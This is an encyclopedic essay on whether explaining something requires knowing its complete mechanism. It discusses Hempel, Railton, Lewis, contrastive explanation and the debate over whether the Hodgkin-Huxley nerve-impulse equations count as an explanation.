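# Whether explaining or appreciating something requires knowing its complete mechanism

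## What the question asks and the terms it needs

In the philosophy of science, a mechanism is a set of parts whose organised activities produce something, as the muscle and valves of a heart drive blood round the body. Scientists in many fields, especially biology, explain things by finding their mechanisms. Yet nobody knows how anything works down to the last particle, and people explain, use and admire many things whose workings they could not describe. Philosophers disagree about how much of a mechanism an explanation needs, and whether understanding or appreciating a thing needs as much. Part of the disagreement is about how science works, but much of it arises because people use the words "complete" and "requires" in several ways.

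A child asks why the ice in her glass floats. A parent can answer that ice weighs less than the same volume of water. If she asks why, the parent may add that water swells by about nine per cent when it freezes. A chemistry teacher could explain that each water molecule in ice bonds to four neighbours, forming an open lattice that holds the molecules further apart than in the liquid. A deeper explanation would describe these hydrogen bonds in terms of electric charge, and a still deeper one would use the quantum mechanics of electrons. Most parents stop after a sentence or two, and the child goes back to her drink without hearing most of the physics.

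An explanation can also stop too early. Wesley Salmon, an American philosopher whose work on causal explanation shaped the present debate, imagined a child who asks why the waves are creeping towards her sandcastle and is told only that tides regularly come in and go out. Siegel and Craver (2024), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, object that low tide does not cause high tide, and that the relative position of the moon and the earth causes both. "Ice always floats" would likewise only state a regularity. The parent's answer about ice is better because a thing's weight for its volume does affect whether it floats.

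### Phenomena and mechanisms

The phenomenon is the event, regularity or capacity that someone wants explained. Every mechanism is a mechanism of some phenomenon, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), what belongs to a mechanism depends on what is relevant to its phenomenon. The mechanism therefore depends on which question is asked. Why ice floats rather than sinks, why a particular ice cube floats with about eight per cent of its bulk above the surface, and why that cube is in the glass at all are questions about three different phenomena. The person who poured the drink is part of the explanation only for the third.

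Philosophers have proposed many definitions of a mechanism since the 1990s. Most now accept a minimal one, on which a mechanism consists of parts whose activities and interactions, suitably organised, are responsible for the phenomenon. Some older definitions required a mechanism to work regularly, but the minimal one includes mechanisms that work only once. A mechanism must be organised, but it need not be a machine, work by pushing and pulling, or behave predictably. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a sandpile, whose mass is the sum of its grains' masses however they are arranged, with a mantle clock, which runs only if the right parts are in the right places and move at the right times. The volume of ice also depends on organisation, since the same molecules sit closer together in liquid water and take up less room.

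Mechanisms also nest inside one another. Water presses harder on the bottom of an ice cube than on its top, and the cube settles where the net upward push equals its weight. In this mechanism for floating, the whole cube is one part. The cube's low density is a further phenomenon, with its own mechanism whose parts are molecules. A mechanistic explanation shows how parts, their activities and their organisation produce a phenomenon, and it can do so at either level.

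### Looking back and looking inward

A causal-history explanation (philosophers say "etiological") accounts for a thing by what led up to it, and a constitutive explanation accounts for it by what goes on inside it. Siegel and Craver's example is the kidney, which keeps the concentration of the blood steady. A causal-history explanation of that capacity describes how kidneys evolved by natural selection, or how they develop in the embryo, while a constitutive explanation describes how the kidney's filters and tubules work together now.

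Their other example shows why the distinction matters. Anna's balloon pops because she has been heating it with a hair dryer. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates the pressure p, volume V and temperature T of a quantity n of gas (R is a constant). At roughly constant pressure, the gas expands as its temperature rises, so the law and the hair dryer together explain the pop without reference to molecules. But the law can't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only describes that regularity. A constitutive explanation has to include the molecules, which move faster as the gas warms and strike the walls of the balloon with more force. Anyone who claims that explaining requires a mechanism therefore needs to specify which sort of explanation they mean.

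### Difference-makers and interventions

The hair dryer explains the pop because it made a difference. A difference-maker is a factor that, if changed, would change the phenomenon. An experimenter tests whether a factor is a difference-maker by intervening, which means changing the factor in a way that can affect the outcome only through that factor. The philosopher James Woodward built a theory of causal explanation on this idea, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates it with a spring that obeys Hooke's law, F = −kX. Here X is how far someone has stretched the spring, k is its stiffness, and F is the force with which it pulls back (hence the minus sign).

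If k is 200 newtons per metre, the spring pulls back with 200 × 0.05 = 10 newtons when stretched by 5 centimetres, and with 20 newtons when stretched by 10. A spring twice as stiff would pull back with 20 newtons at 5 centimetres, but painting the original spring red would leave its pull at 10. Extension and stiffness therefore make a difference to the force, but colour does not. The law holds only within a certain range. If this spring follows it only up to 15 centimetres, the formula still gives 80 newtons at 40 centimetres, though the wire has by then bent out of shape or snapped. Within the range, someone who knows the formula can answer a series of what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions" without knowing anything about the atoms in the steel.

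The parent's answer about ice passes the same test. Dissolving salt in the water makes the water denser, so the cube floats higher. In pure alcohol, which is less dense than ice, the cube sinks. Dyeing the cube blue doesn't affect how it floats.

### Explanations in the world and explanations people give

"Explanation" is ambiguous. Salmon distinguished an "ontic" view, on which explanations are things or structures in the world, from an "epistemic" one, on which they are representations of the world. In the ontic sense, the lattice explains why ice floats, whether or not anyone has ever described it. In the epistemic sense, an explanation is something that a person says, writes or draws. Only an explanation in this second sense, such as a parent's account of the lattice, can be vague or have missing steps, so worries about incomplete explanations apply to this sense.

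Explaining a phenomenon means telling someone why or how it occurs. Understanding why something is so means grasping the reason well enough to work out what would follow if things were different, and it comes in degrees. Appreciating means either finding value or beauty in something or taking in what a fact means for oneself.

An account can make a phenomenon intelligible and still be false, so the feeling that an explanation makes sense is weak evidence that it is right. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, give an example from the 1950s. The physicist George Gamow proposed that amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, line up by dropping into holes in the DNA helix, and James Watson revised the proposal to place the holes in RNA, a related molecule. The scheme showed how a cell might put amino acids in order. Biologists then found that the RNA in ribosomes,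 where cells assemble proteins, was similar in species whose DNA differed greatly, so its holes could hardly sort amino acids into such different proteins.

### Three meanings of "complete"

A complete account of a mechanism might be one that includes every detail. For a thirty-gram ice cube, that would mean giving the position and motion of each of about 10²⁴ molecules, which hardly anyone asks for. In correspondence reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Carl Craver denies that more detail always makes a better explanation, a view some critics attribute to him. He accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy, and that scientists have good practical reasons to leave things out.

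More often, "complete" means including every relevant detail. Baetu (2015), in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, summarises the usual standard. A complete account includes all the relevant parts and activities, with their properties and organisation, and has "productive continuity", meaning that each stage leads to the next without a gap. An account with known gaps is called a mechanism sketch. What counts as relevant depends on the phenomenon being explained. The facts that determined the exact pattern of cracks in a shattered window are relevant to explaining the pattern, but not to explaining why the window shattered at all. The spacing of the molecules is relevant to why ice floats, but the shape of the glass holding it is not.

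On the most demanding reading, a complete mechanism includes every level down to fundamental physics. Kinney (2018) observes in *Getting the Details Just Right* that if physics can in principle describe everything, then every other science leaves some details out. By this standard, no biologist or geologist has ever given a complete explanation of anything. Working scientists do not hold themselves to this standard. Machamer, Darden and Craver describe how each field "bottoms out" in parts and activities that its members take to be unproblematic. In 1999, molecular biologists stopped at molecules and ions and seldom went on to the quantum level. They could still call a description complete if every step was intelligible by the standards of their field at the time.

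An explanation's depth and its level of detail can vary separately. The philosopher Michael Strevens starts from the causal influences that fundamental physics describes and removes those that make no difference to the event being explained. The remaining explanation is short but still grounded in physics.

### Four meanings of "requires"

The claim that explaining requires a mechanism can mean any of these:

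- a mechanism for the phenomenon exists;
- somebody knows that mechanism;
- the person explaining knows it;
- the explanation states it.

The parent's first answer, that ice weighs less than the same volume of water, is true only because a mechanism holds the molecules apart. But not every explanation needs an underlying mechanism, because physicists also explain things by fundamental laws, which by definition have no mechanism beneath them.

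A statement can explain something even if nobody knows the mechanism. Galileo argued in 1612 that ice floats because it is lighter than water, while his opponents attributed it to the ice's shape. Chemists did not describe the hydrogen bond until about 1920. If explanations required someone to know the mechanism, Galileo's remark would have become one only three centuries after he made it, which is hard to believe. A parent explaining something to a child doesn't need to know the mechanism either. A crystallographer and a bus driver can give their children the same true sentence, and both children learn the same thing from it, although the crystallographer will be better able to answer follow-up questions.

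Whether the explanation has to state the mechanism depends on what that next question is. The first answer didn't mention molecules and didn't need to. But suppose the child asks why ice is lighter. Saying that water swells when it freezes hardly helps, because that only restates the fact that ice weighs less for its size. Her question is constitutive, so an answer has to say something about what is inside the ice. Craver and his colleague David Kaplan hold that a constitutive explanation must include some details of the mechanism but need not include all of them.

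Three meanings of "complete" and four of "requires" make twelve possible claims, which differ enormously in strength. One claim, that some mechanism makes ice float, is close to trivial. Another requires an explanation to state every detail of a mechanism, which no explanation has ever done.

### Where the demand for mechanisms comes from

In the seventeenth century Descartes, Gassendi and Boyle hoped to explain all change by matter moving and touching other matter, without the forms and purposes that Aristotle's followers relied on. Chemists and physicists later added attraction, bonding and electric current to the things that parts can do. In the twentieth century Carl Hempel and other logical empiricists held that to explain an event is to deduce it from laws and starting conditions. Critics replied that one can deduce the height of a flagpole from its shadow, or forecast a storm from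 a falling barometer, without explaining either. Salmon concluded in 1984 that to explain a thing is to place it in the causal structure of the world, but he worked mostly with physical cases such as colliding billiard balls and said little about how the parts of a whole explain what it does.

Machamer and colleagues took up that neglected side in 2000, with cases from neurobiology and molecular biology. They searched the titles and abstracts of *Nature* and its sister journals from 1992 to 1997 for the word "mechanism" and found 597 hits. They wrote that in many fields a satisfactory explanation requires a description of a mechanism, but they did not claim this of all explanations.

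## Explanations that are incomplete and still explain

Carl Hempel treated explaining as deduction from laws. By that standard, almost every answer people give to a "why?" is incomplete, but he did not think this made the answers worthless. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965), he compared explanations to mathematical proofs, because both can have harmless gaps or serious ones. Mathematicians leave out steps that a trained reader can supply, and their arguments still prove the theorem. But a gap can also be fatal, as in the many attempts to derive Euclid's parallel postulate from his other postulates.

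### Hempel's three kinds of incompleteness

For Hempel, an explanation is complete if its laws and particular facts logically imply the sentence that describes what happened. (If the laws are statistical, it is complete if they make that sentence as probable as the explanation claims.)

Suppose someone says that a lump of butter melted because the cook put it in a hot pan. The speaker leaves out that butter melts at about 35 °C and that the pan was hotter than that, but everyone takes such facts for granted. Hempel called this sort of explanation elliptical and considered its incompleteness harmless.

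A partial explanation has a gap that common knowledge can't fill. Hempel took his example from Freud's *Psychopathology of Everyday Life*. Back from holiday, Freud was eager to work but had few patients. One had written that she would arrive on 20 October. In September he found that he had written "Thursday, October 20th" in his daily notes, under the correct date. He explained the slip by his wish that the patient were already there. Hempel granted him a law he had not stated, that when someone with a strong wish makes a slip, the slip expresses the wish. But the law and the wish imply only that Freud's slip would express the wish somehow. He might have written the patient's name among that day's appointments instead. The account explains why his slip concerned her arrival, but not why he wrote that date.

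An explanation sketch is vaguer still. Suppose a historian writes that bad harvests helped cause the French Revolution. Readers can't supply the missing laws and facts, so someone would have to find out how far bread prices rose, where, and what hungry people then did. *Explanation Sketches* (1965), a discussion of Hempel's view of historical writing, quotes his remark that filling out a sketch takes further empirical research "for which the sketch suggests the direction".

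A complete explanation in Hempel's sense need not describe a mechanism. For example, copper rods lengthen when they get hotter, and this copper rod got hotter, so it lengthened. That argument meets his standard without mentioning atoms, though it doesn't explain why heat lengthens copper.

### Complete relative to a sentence

Suppose someone heats a copper rod and pulls on its ends at the same time. We can deduce that the rod will lengthen by considering only the heating or only the pulling. Each argument leaves out one of the causes, yet Hempel held that either is enough to explain why the rod lengthened. Neither explains how much it lengthened. Warming a one-metre copper rod by 50 °C lengthens it by about 0.85 millimetres, so if the rod grew by a full millimetre, an explanation of that amount has to include the pull.

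Whether an explanation is complete therefore depends on the sentence being explained. People also ask for a complete explanation of a whole event, such as the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79, without choosing a sentence about it. In *Two Models of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel (1962) called this notion of completeness "self-defeating" because such an event has infinitely many aspects, and no finite set of statements could account for them all. The aspects of the eruption include the temperature of the lava at every point, what happened to each animal, the presence of certain victims' remains in a museum in Naples, and everything written about the eruption since. Narrower questions, such as why the eruption lasted as long as it did or why it killed so many people in Pompeii, may still have complete answers.

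Hempel also rejected what he called explanatory closure, in which an explanation includes an explanation of every fact and law it uses. Those explanations would use other facts and laws, which would need explaining too, and so on without end.

### Ideal texts and causal histories

In *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, the American philosopher Peter Railton (1981) supposed that each phenomenon has an ideal explanatory text, but he did not require an explanation to give the whole text. The text traces every step that led to the phenomenon, derives the laws involved from deeper theory, and describes the mechanisms at every level. If time has no beginning, or is infinitely divisible, the text is infinitely long. A statement explains the phenomenon to the extent that it reduces a person's uncertainty about what this text contains.

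Answers fall on a continuum of how much they explain. If a physicist says that a muon (a short-lived relative of the electron) decayed "because it was unstable", the answer explains very little, but it does rule out a collision with another particle. "Because that rock contains uranium" is a rather better explanation of why a Geiger counter is clicking, though it leaves out radioactive decay and how the counter works. Someone who attributes a lobster's blue colour to a rare random mutation has named the process and given a rough idea of how probable it was.

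Railton's milkweed example shows how far he had moved from Hempel. A healthy milkweed has a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving the next 24 hours, and a plant sprayed with a certain herbicide has a 5 per cent chance. One sprayed plant is alive the next day. Railton's explanation is that it had a 5 per cent chance of surviving and, by chance, survived. Salmon recounts in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)* that Hempel did not accept an account as an explanation if it made the event improbable. Railton replied that improbable things do happen, and that an explanation should state their actual probability. If the outcome was truly a matter of chance, even the ideal text contains no reason why this plant lived rather than died. The text also stops at fundamental laws, for which there is no deeper reason.

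Nobody has tried to write such a text, and Railton did not think this mattered. He argued that scientists want to be able to fill in any part of it, and that they divide the labour. A chemist may not care where her reagents came from, while a cosmologist wants to know how the elements formed and a geologist wants to know how they spread over the earth's surface.

David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation* (1986), proposed a simpler view, that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. In his example, the causes of a car crash include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, and each of these has its own causes, going back to the driver's childhood and his grandmother's birth. Lewis calls the whole truth about this history "the whole explanation" and doubts that anyone could know it. A road engineer who blames the corner and a judge who blames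 the drinking need not disagree about what happened, because they are interested in different parts of the same history.

Explanatory information can also be negative. If someone asks why a CIA man was there when His Excellency dropped dead, the answer may be that it was a coincidence. This names no cause, but it rules out a plot. Lewis adds that some questions have complete answers ("Who done it?" "Professor Plum"), but why-questions always get partial ones. An answer may contain too little information, be false, tell the listener nothing new, or be more than the listener can take in. According to Lewis, a description of Melbourne's trams can have the same faults.

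Lewis's thesis covers only events. Walt is immune to smallpox because he has antibodies, but the antibodies don't cause his immunity, since his immunity consists in having them. Lewis agrees that this explains something but places it outside his thesis. Railton's text can include such constitutive explanations because it covers every level.

### Why this rather than that

Lewis and Railton leave open which part of the history or text an answer should give. A contrast often settles this. *Lipton and inference to the best explanation* credits the philosopher Bas van Fraassen with the view that a why-question has the form "Why P, rather than Q?" In van Fraassen's example, someone asks why Adam ate the apple. The question may be why Adam rather than Eve ate it, why he ate the apple rather than a pear, or why he ate it rather than throwing it away. Adam's hunger might answer the last question,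 but it wouldn't explain why he ate an apple rather than a pear.

The philosopher Peter Lipton used the example of paresis, a late form of syphilis that attacks the brain. Only people with untreated syphilis develop it, and most of them never do. In his example, Smith has paresis and Jones does not. Hempel would not have accepted untreated syphilis as an explanation of why Smith fell ill, because it made his paresis possible but improbable. Yet if Jones never had syphilis, it explains why Smith rather than Jones has paresis. Lipton's rule is that an explanation of such a difference should cite a cause of one outcome that has no counterpart in the history of the other.

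Suppose that a third man, Brown, also had untreated syphilis but did not develop paresis. Smith's syphilis still explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis, but it doesn't explain why he rather than Brown did. To explain that, a doctor would have to find another difference between Smith and Brown, or conclude that there was none and that Smith was unlucky.

The contrast in asking why Smith rather than Jones fell ill adds something to the question. We can't answer it by explaining Smith's illness and then showing that it ruled out Jones's, because, as Lipton points out, both men could have had paresis.

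Van Fraassen holds that the context of a question determines both the contrast and what counts as relevant. That seems too permissive. Astrologers might consider the position of the planets relevant to Smith's paresis, but the planets would still not explain it. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, report that Salmon made a similar objection, that context alone can't capture objective relevance, and suggested using Railton's ideal text to fill the gap. The questioner then chooses which part of the text to ask about, but this choice doesn't affect what the text contains.

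### Explaining a pattern without predicting a case

The economist Friedrich Hayek described explanations that leave out nearly all the particular facts. One of his examples was how footpaths form in wild country. At first each walker picks whatever route looks easiest. Walking on a route makes it easier for the next person, so more people take it, and in time a few clear tracks replace many faint ones. Someone who understands this can explain why tracks form, but can't say where any of them will run without knowing about the ground, the first walkers and where they were going. Hayek called this an "explanation of the principle". It can still be tested, because it would be wrong if people kept using hundreds of equally faint routes for years.

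Under Hempel's classification, the footpath model partially explains why a track runs past a particular oak, since it implies only that there will be a track somewhere. To explain why there are tracks at all, the model may need only a few assumptions that everyone shares. Lewis similarly points out that meteorologists know a good deal about the causal processes common in storms, though the laws needed to predict exactly what a given storm will do may be too complicated to discover.

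Hayek also held that explanation and prediction are only about kinds of phenomena, never individual events. Hempel disagreed, because an astronomer who explains the solar eclipse of 20 July 1963 has explained a particular event, even if she says nothing about the sun's temperature that day. The footpath example does not depend on Hayek's stronger claim.

### If explaining required completeness

These cases support an argument against the strictest demand for completeness:

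1. Suppose that a statement explains something only if it gives every cause, at every level, and every law involved.
2. Nobody has ever stated, or even known, that much about anything.
3. So nobody has ever explained anything.
4. But people have explained some things.
5. So the supposition is false.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject the second or the fourth step. The second is hard to deny if "complete" is defined as in the first step. Someone might use the word in a weaker sense, for instance to mean that an explanation must include every factor relevant to the question, and the argument doesn't apply to that requirement.

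For the fourth step, Hempel gives a good example from a newspaper. A man could not understand why his house got cold whenever he watched television in winter. The set stood directly under the thermostat and warmed it, which shut off the heating. Most people would say that this explained the cold, even if the man had no idea how a thermostat works. A sceptic who insists that, strictly speaking, nobody has explained it would still need a way to distinguish this answer from "houses get cold in winter", and people normally do that by saying that only the first explains the cold.

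A defender of completeness may reply that completeness is an ideal, not a requirement, and that incomplete explanations do explain, but explain better as they come closer to the full account. This is roughly Railton's position, and the argument doesn't refute it, but it is harder to say what "closer" means. If the full account is infinitely long, every finite answer gives the same vanishing share of it, so we can't rank answers by that share. Railton ranked them by how much uncertainty they remove, but admitted that he had no satisfactory theory of information in this sense.

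The reply still leaves a threshold between enough information and not enough. Lewis calls this line fuzzy, and where it falls depends on the question. Freud's wish may be enough to explain why his slip concerned a patient without explaining why he wrote that particular date.

### Whether "some information" is too little

If any information about an event's causes explains it, explaining may be too easy. In his encyclopedia article *Causal explanation*, which shares its title with Lewis's essay, Bradford Skow works out how little Lewis requires. A complete hypothesis about an event lists its causes and says there were no others. On Lewis's account, a statement gives explanatory information if it rules out at least one such hypothesis. Suppose Skow breaks a window with a baseball bat. "The window broke because there are no ghosts" counts as an explanation on this account, because it rules out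 every hypothesis on which a ghost helped break the window.

Lewis's defenders can say that the sentence is true but pointless, since everyone knows there are no ghosts. Skow doubts that this reply handles every case. If radioactive decay has no cause, then "this radium atom decayed because its decay was uncaused" rules out every hypothesis that names a cause. It might even tell the listener something new, yet it hardly seems to explain the decay.

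Hempel's and Railton's accounts both count some information as explanatory even though it explains little or nothing. Suppose the copper rod that lengthened also has someone's initials on it. An argument showing that the rod lengthened also shows that it "lengthened or has initials on it", so by Hempel's definition the argument partly explains the initials. Hempel noticed this and did not try to repair the definition. Railton noticed that "the ideal text contains more than a hundred words" is information about that text, and accepted it as an extremely poor explanation.

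Woodward's theory requires an explanation to show how the outcome could have been different, which excludes the ghosts. Skow objects that it also excludes some true explanations. In his example, he breaks a window with a bat, but confederates were waiting to break it at the same moment and in the same way if he failed to swing. "The window broke because he hit it with a bat" is still a true explanation, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know how to save the window.

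Contrast handles these examples better. Lewis says that when someone asks why one thing happened rather than another, the answer should leave out whatever would also have belonged to the history of the alternative. He visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford or Uppsala, because Monash University invited him. His liking for good philosophy and plenty of trains was also a cause, but it would have been a cause of the other visits too. Similarly, the absence of ghosts can't explain why the window broke rather than staying whole, because there would have been no ghosts either way. The blow with the bat can explain it, because an unbroken window would have had no such blow in its history, whatever the confederates were planning. For the radium atom, the answer leaves out the lack of a cause, because the atom would have had no cause for staying intact either.

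Specifying a contrast does not settle how much information is enough. Lewis defends the doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep, arguing that this at least rules out dishonest merchants secretly giving each patient some other drug. The doctor's answer points to the opium if we ask why the patient fell asleep rather than staying awake, but it only repeats the question if we ask why opium rather than sugar makes people sleepy.

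### How people judge completeness

In *How people detect incomplete explanations* (2018), the psychologists Korman and Khemlani tested what makes an explanation seem complete to ordinary people. They proposed that an explanation seems complete when a person can picture it as a single possibility, and incomplete when it takes two or more. They cite Hempel among philosophers who think the notion of a complete explanation makes no sense, although the remark they quote is about explaining every aspect of a whole event.

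In their first experiment, 51 people recruited online imagined that they were teachers marking students' explanations of some event C. The explanations were about invented things, such as a factory device called a Zindo, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Some were chains (A causes B, and B causes C), some gave a common cause (A causes B, and A causes C), some gave a common effect (A causes C, and B causes C), and some had only one step (A causes C). The participants rated each explanation from 1 (definitely incomplete) to 5 (definitely complete).

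Korman and Khemlani had predicted that both kinds of chain, including the single step, would score higher than the other structures. Chains averaged 3.13 and the other structures 2.93, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.13). The single-step explanations had lowered the average for chains. In the second experiment, which was preregistered, they dropped the single steps and tested 50 people.

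| Structure of the explanation | Average, first experiment | Average, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A causes B, and B causes C | 3.56 | 3.26 |
| A causes C, and B causes C | 3.02 | 2.83 |
| A causes B, and A causes C | 2.84 | 2.64 |
| A causes C | 2.71 | not included |

In both experiments the two-step chains scored reliably higher than the common causes and common effects, though in the second experiment their lead over common effects was only just significant (p = 0.04). That fits the theory that people look for a single possibility. But the single step also describes a single possibility, and it scored lowest. Korman and Khemlani treat it as an exception.

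The results can also be read without making an exception. In the common-cause explanations, A causing B has no bearing on why C happened, so these explanations account for C no better than the single step does, and they scored about the same. Only the two-step chain includes something between the cause and C. People may have rated it higher because they heard how A leads to C, but their ratings still stayed well short of "definitely complete".

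## What a complete mechanistic explanation would contain

Philosophers who disagree about how much detail a mechanistic explanation needs often argue over the same example, the nerve impulse. A nerve cell fires by sending a pulse of voltage, called an action potential, along its axon, the long fibre that carries signals away from the cell body. At rest, the voltage inside the cell is typically 60 to 70 millivolts lower than outside. As the pulse passes, the inside briefly becomes positive relative to the outside, then drops below its resting voltage before returning to it.

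The English physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley studied the giant axon of the squid, which is about half a millimetre thick. Their 1952 paper, *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, put their results into equations that predict the shape and speed of the nerve impulse. They did this without knowing what the membrane around the axon was made of or how thick it was. Philosophers still disagree about whether they had explained the impulse.

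### The membrane current equation

There is more sodium outside an axon than inside, and more potassium inside than outside. Both are present as positively charged atoms (ions). During an impulse, the membrane first lets sodium through, and sodium flows in and makes the inside more positive. Slightly later the membrane lets potassium through, and potassium flows out and makes the inside negative again.

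Hodgkin and Huxley measured these flows with a voltage clamp, a circuit that holds the membrane at a chosen voltage and records the current needed to keep it there. They then wrote the total current as a sum:

I = C·dV/dt + gK·n⁴·(V − VK) + gNa·m³·h·(V − VNa) + gL·(V − VL)

Here I is the current through each square centimetre of membrane, and V is how far the voltage has moved from its resting value. (Hodgkin and Huxley counted a rise in voltage as negative. The signs here follow modern textbooks.)

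| Term | What it describes |
|---|---|
| C·dV/dt | Charge building up on the two faces of the membrane, which acts as a capacitor. C is its capacitance, and dV/dt is how fast the voltage is changing. |
| gK·n⁴·(V − VK) | The potassium current. gK is the membrane's maximum conductance for potassium (how easily potassium can cross), and n⁴ is the fraction of it available at that moment. At the voltage VK potassium has no net tendency to move, so V − VK measures the force driving it across. |
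| gNa·m³·h·(V − VNa) | The sodium current. When the voltage rises, m rises quickly and lets sodium in, while h falls more slowly and shuts it off. |
| gL·(V − VL) | A small leak of chloride and other ions. |

The quantities n, m and h lie between 0 and 1, and each has its own equation for how fast it changes at a given voltage. The voltage therefore affects the conductances, which affect the current, which affects the voltage again.

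Suppose an experimenter raises the voltage by 27 millivolts and holds it there. By Hodgkin and Huxley's formulas, n rises from 0.32 to 0.70. The potassium conductance is n⁴ times its maximum of 36 millisiemens per square centimetre, so it rises from about 0.4 to about 8.6. This is more than a twentyfold increase, although n only slightly more than doubles. The fourth power also delays the rise. At 6.3 °C, n completes 63 per cent of its rise in 3.4 milliseconds, but the conductance completes only 38 per cent of its rise in that time. Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power because their recordings showed a delay of this kind. A fifth or sixth power might have fitted even better, but they did not think it worth the extra complication.

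To predict how fast an impulse travels, Hodgkin and Huxley had to guess a speed and calculate the voltage step by step, trying different speeds until the voltage returned to rest instead of heading towards plus or minus infinity. The result was 18.8 metres per second, about 11 per cent below the 21.2 they had measured in the same fibre. They also predicted that a sudden rise of about 6 millivolts would be just enough to set off an impulse, and the measured threshold was about 8. All the constants came from voltage-clamp recordings, and none were adjusted to fit the impulses. However, the equations implied that too much potassium crosses the membrane in each impulse, and Hodgkin and Huxley had no satisfactory explanation for this.

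### Craver's case that the model was a sketch

Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, argues that these equations did not explain the action potential. Accurate prediction is not enough, he points out, because Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles predicted where the planets would appear without explaining why they move. He uses several terms to say what such models lack:

- A mechanism sketch has gaps. Sometimes a question mark in a diagram shows the gap, but often a "filler term" such as "activate" or "encode" hides it.
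- A how-possibly model describes parts and activities that could produce the phenomenon, without good evidence that they exist.
- A how-actually model describes the parts and activities that do produce it.

Two sliding sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but a description of how they work does not explain how most people actually multiply.

Hodgkin and Huxley suggested a physical meaning for n. Potassium might cross the membrane at a given place only when four charged particles there are all in the right position. If n is the chance that any one particle is in position, then n⁴ is the chance that all four are. Craver classes this as a how-possibly model, and Hodgkin and Huxley themselves wrote that the success of the equations "is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had in mind, and that equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the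 impulse equally well.

They had already abandoned one how-possibly model, their 1949 proposal that sodium crosses the membrane attached to a negatively charged carrier molecule. If that were right, a rise in voltage should first move the carriers inwards, producing a large outward current before any sodium entered, but the later recordings showed no such current.

Biologists took decades to find out what lets the ions through. In the 1960s Bertil Hille and Clay Armstrong proposed that ions pass through gated protein pores, which they called channels. Craver quotes Hille as recalling that, at meetings between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to declare first that the word had no mechanistic implications. *Acoustic neuromodulation from a basic science prospective* reports that Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann confirmed in 1976 that channels existed,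 using a technique for recording from tiny patches of membrane, and that Roderick MacKinnon's group crystallised a potassium channel in 1998.

A mechanism's side effects can help show which model is right. Hodgkin and Huxley reasoned that if charged parts of the membrane move, their movement must itself carry a small current. They looked for this current and did not find it, but could not rule out one a few per cent as large as the sodium current. Physiologists later detected it. This "gating charge" apparently does nothing for the nerve's signalling, but Craver holds that a how-actually model has to account for it, and for how the axon behaves in laboratory conditions that living squid would never encounter.

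Hodgkin and Huxley knew that ions crossing the membrane produce the impulse, and Craver counts this background knowledge as a partial explanation. But n, m and h only describe how the conductances change. The cause of the changes remained "some-conductance-changing-process-we-know-not-what", and in his view only the discovery of how channels work turned the sketch into an explanation.

### What Hodgkin and Huxley claimed

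Craver supports his reading with Hodgkin and Huxley's statement that their equations might be no more than "an empirical description" of the changes in permeability. But in their next paragraph they consider it established that fairly simple permeability changes are "a sufficient explanation of the wide range of phenomena" the equations fit. Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley’s Achievement?*, quotes both passages and credits the philosopher Marcel Weber with introducing the second to this debate. Together, the passages suggest that Hodgkin and Huxley thought they had explained the impulse by the changes in permeability, but had not explained those changes.

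Craver also quotes Hodgkin and Huxley's remark that details of the mechanism would probably not be settled for some time. In the rest of that sentence, they add that it seemed hard to avoid the conclusion that some part of the membrane moves and behaves as if it had a large charge. Their measurements supported this conclusion. At low voltages, each further rise of 4 millivolts multiplied the sodium conductance by about 2.7. A moving part with a single unit of charge would have needed a rise of about 25 millivolts to produce the same increase, so the part had to carry about six units. Levy notes that this estimate turned out to be accurate.

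Another objection to Craver is that the equations were already causal, even without describing the channels. Craver anticipates this and replies that an equation does not show which of its variables are causes. For example, the same formula relates a pendulum's length to its period, but only the length is a cause. He is right about equations, but Hodgkin and Huxley also had experiments. They set the voltage with a voltage clamp and observed how the conductances changed, which is an intervention in Woodward's sense. This shows that voltage affects conductance, though not how.

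Craver accepts much the same about Snell's law, which relates the angle at which light enters glass to the angle at which it travels inside. He thinks the law can explain why a laser beam bends by a certain amount, but not why light bends at all when it enters glass. By that standard, the 1952 equations explained some things about the impulse.

### Gaps and deliberate omissions

Levy goes further, arguing that leaving out the structure of the channels was part of Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement. On his reading, the model treats the membrane as containing a great many separate gates, each either open or closed. The voltage affects each gate's chance of being open, and the gates act independently. The membrane's total conductance is the sum of the conductances of the open gates. This explains how molecular events add up to a smooth pulse, whatever the gates are made of.

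The number of potassium gates in a patch affects how steady the current is. In the example above, n⁴ reached 0.70⁴, or 0.24, so suppose each gate has a 24 per cent chance of being open. In a patch with 10 gates, 2.4 will be open on average, but the number will typically vary by about 1.4 either way, so the current will flicker. With 10,000 gates, about 2,400 will be open, give or take 43. The current will look smooth because this variation is less than 2 per cent.

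Levy distinguishes a sketch, which omits details its author doesn't know, from an abstraction, which omits details the explanation doesn't need. Filling in the details improves a sketch but may make an abstraction harder to follow. He points out that biologists could confirm the picture of independent gates without knowing what a channel looks like. In 1980 Fred Sigworth and Erwin Neher published recordings from single sodium channels in rat muscle cells. Each channel switched on and off at random, in steps, but several hundred recordings added together gave a smooth current like that of a whole cell. Other researchers had meanwhile adapted the equations to different animals, including John Connor and Charles Stevens, who added a second potassium current to describe neurons in gastropods, the group that includes snails and slugs.

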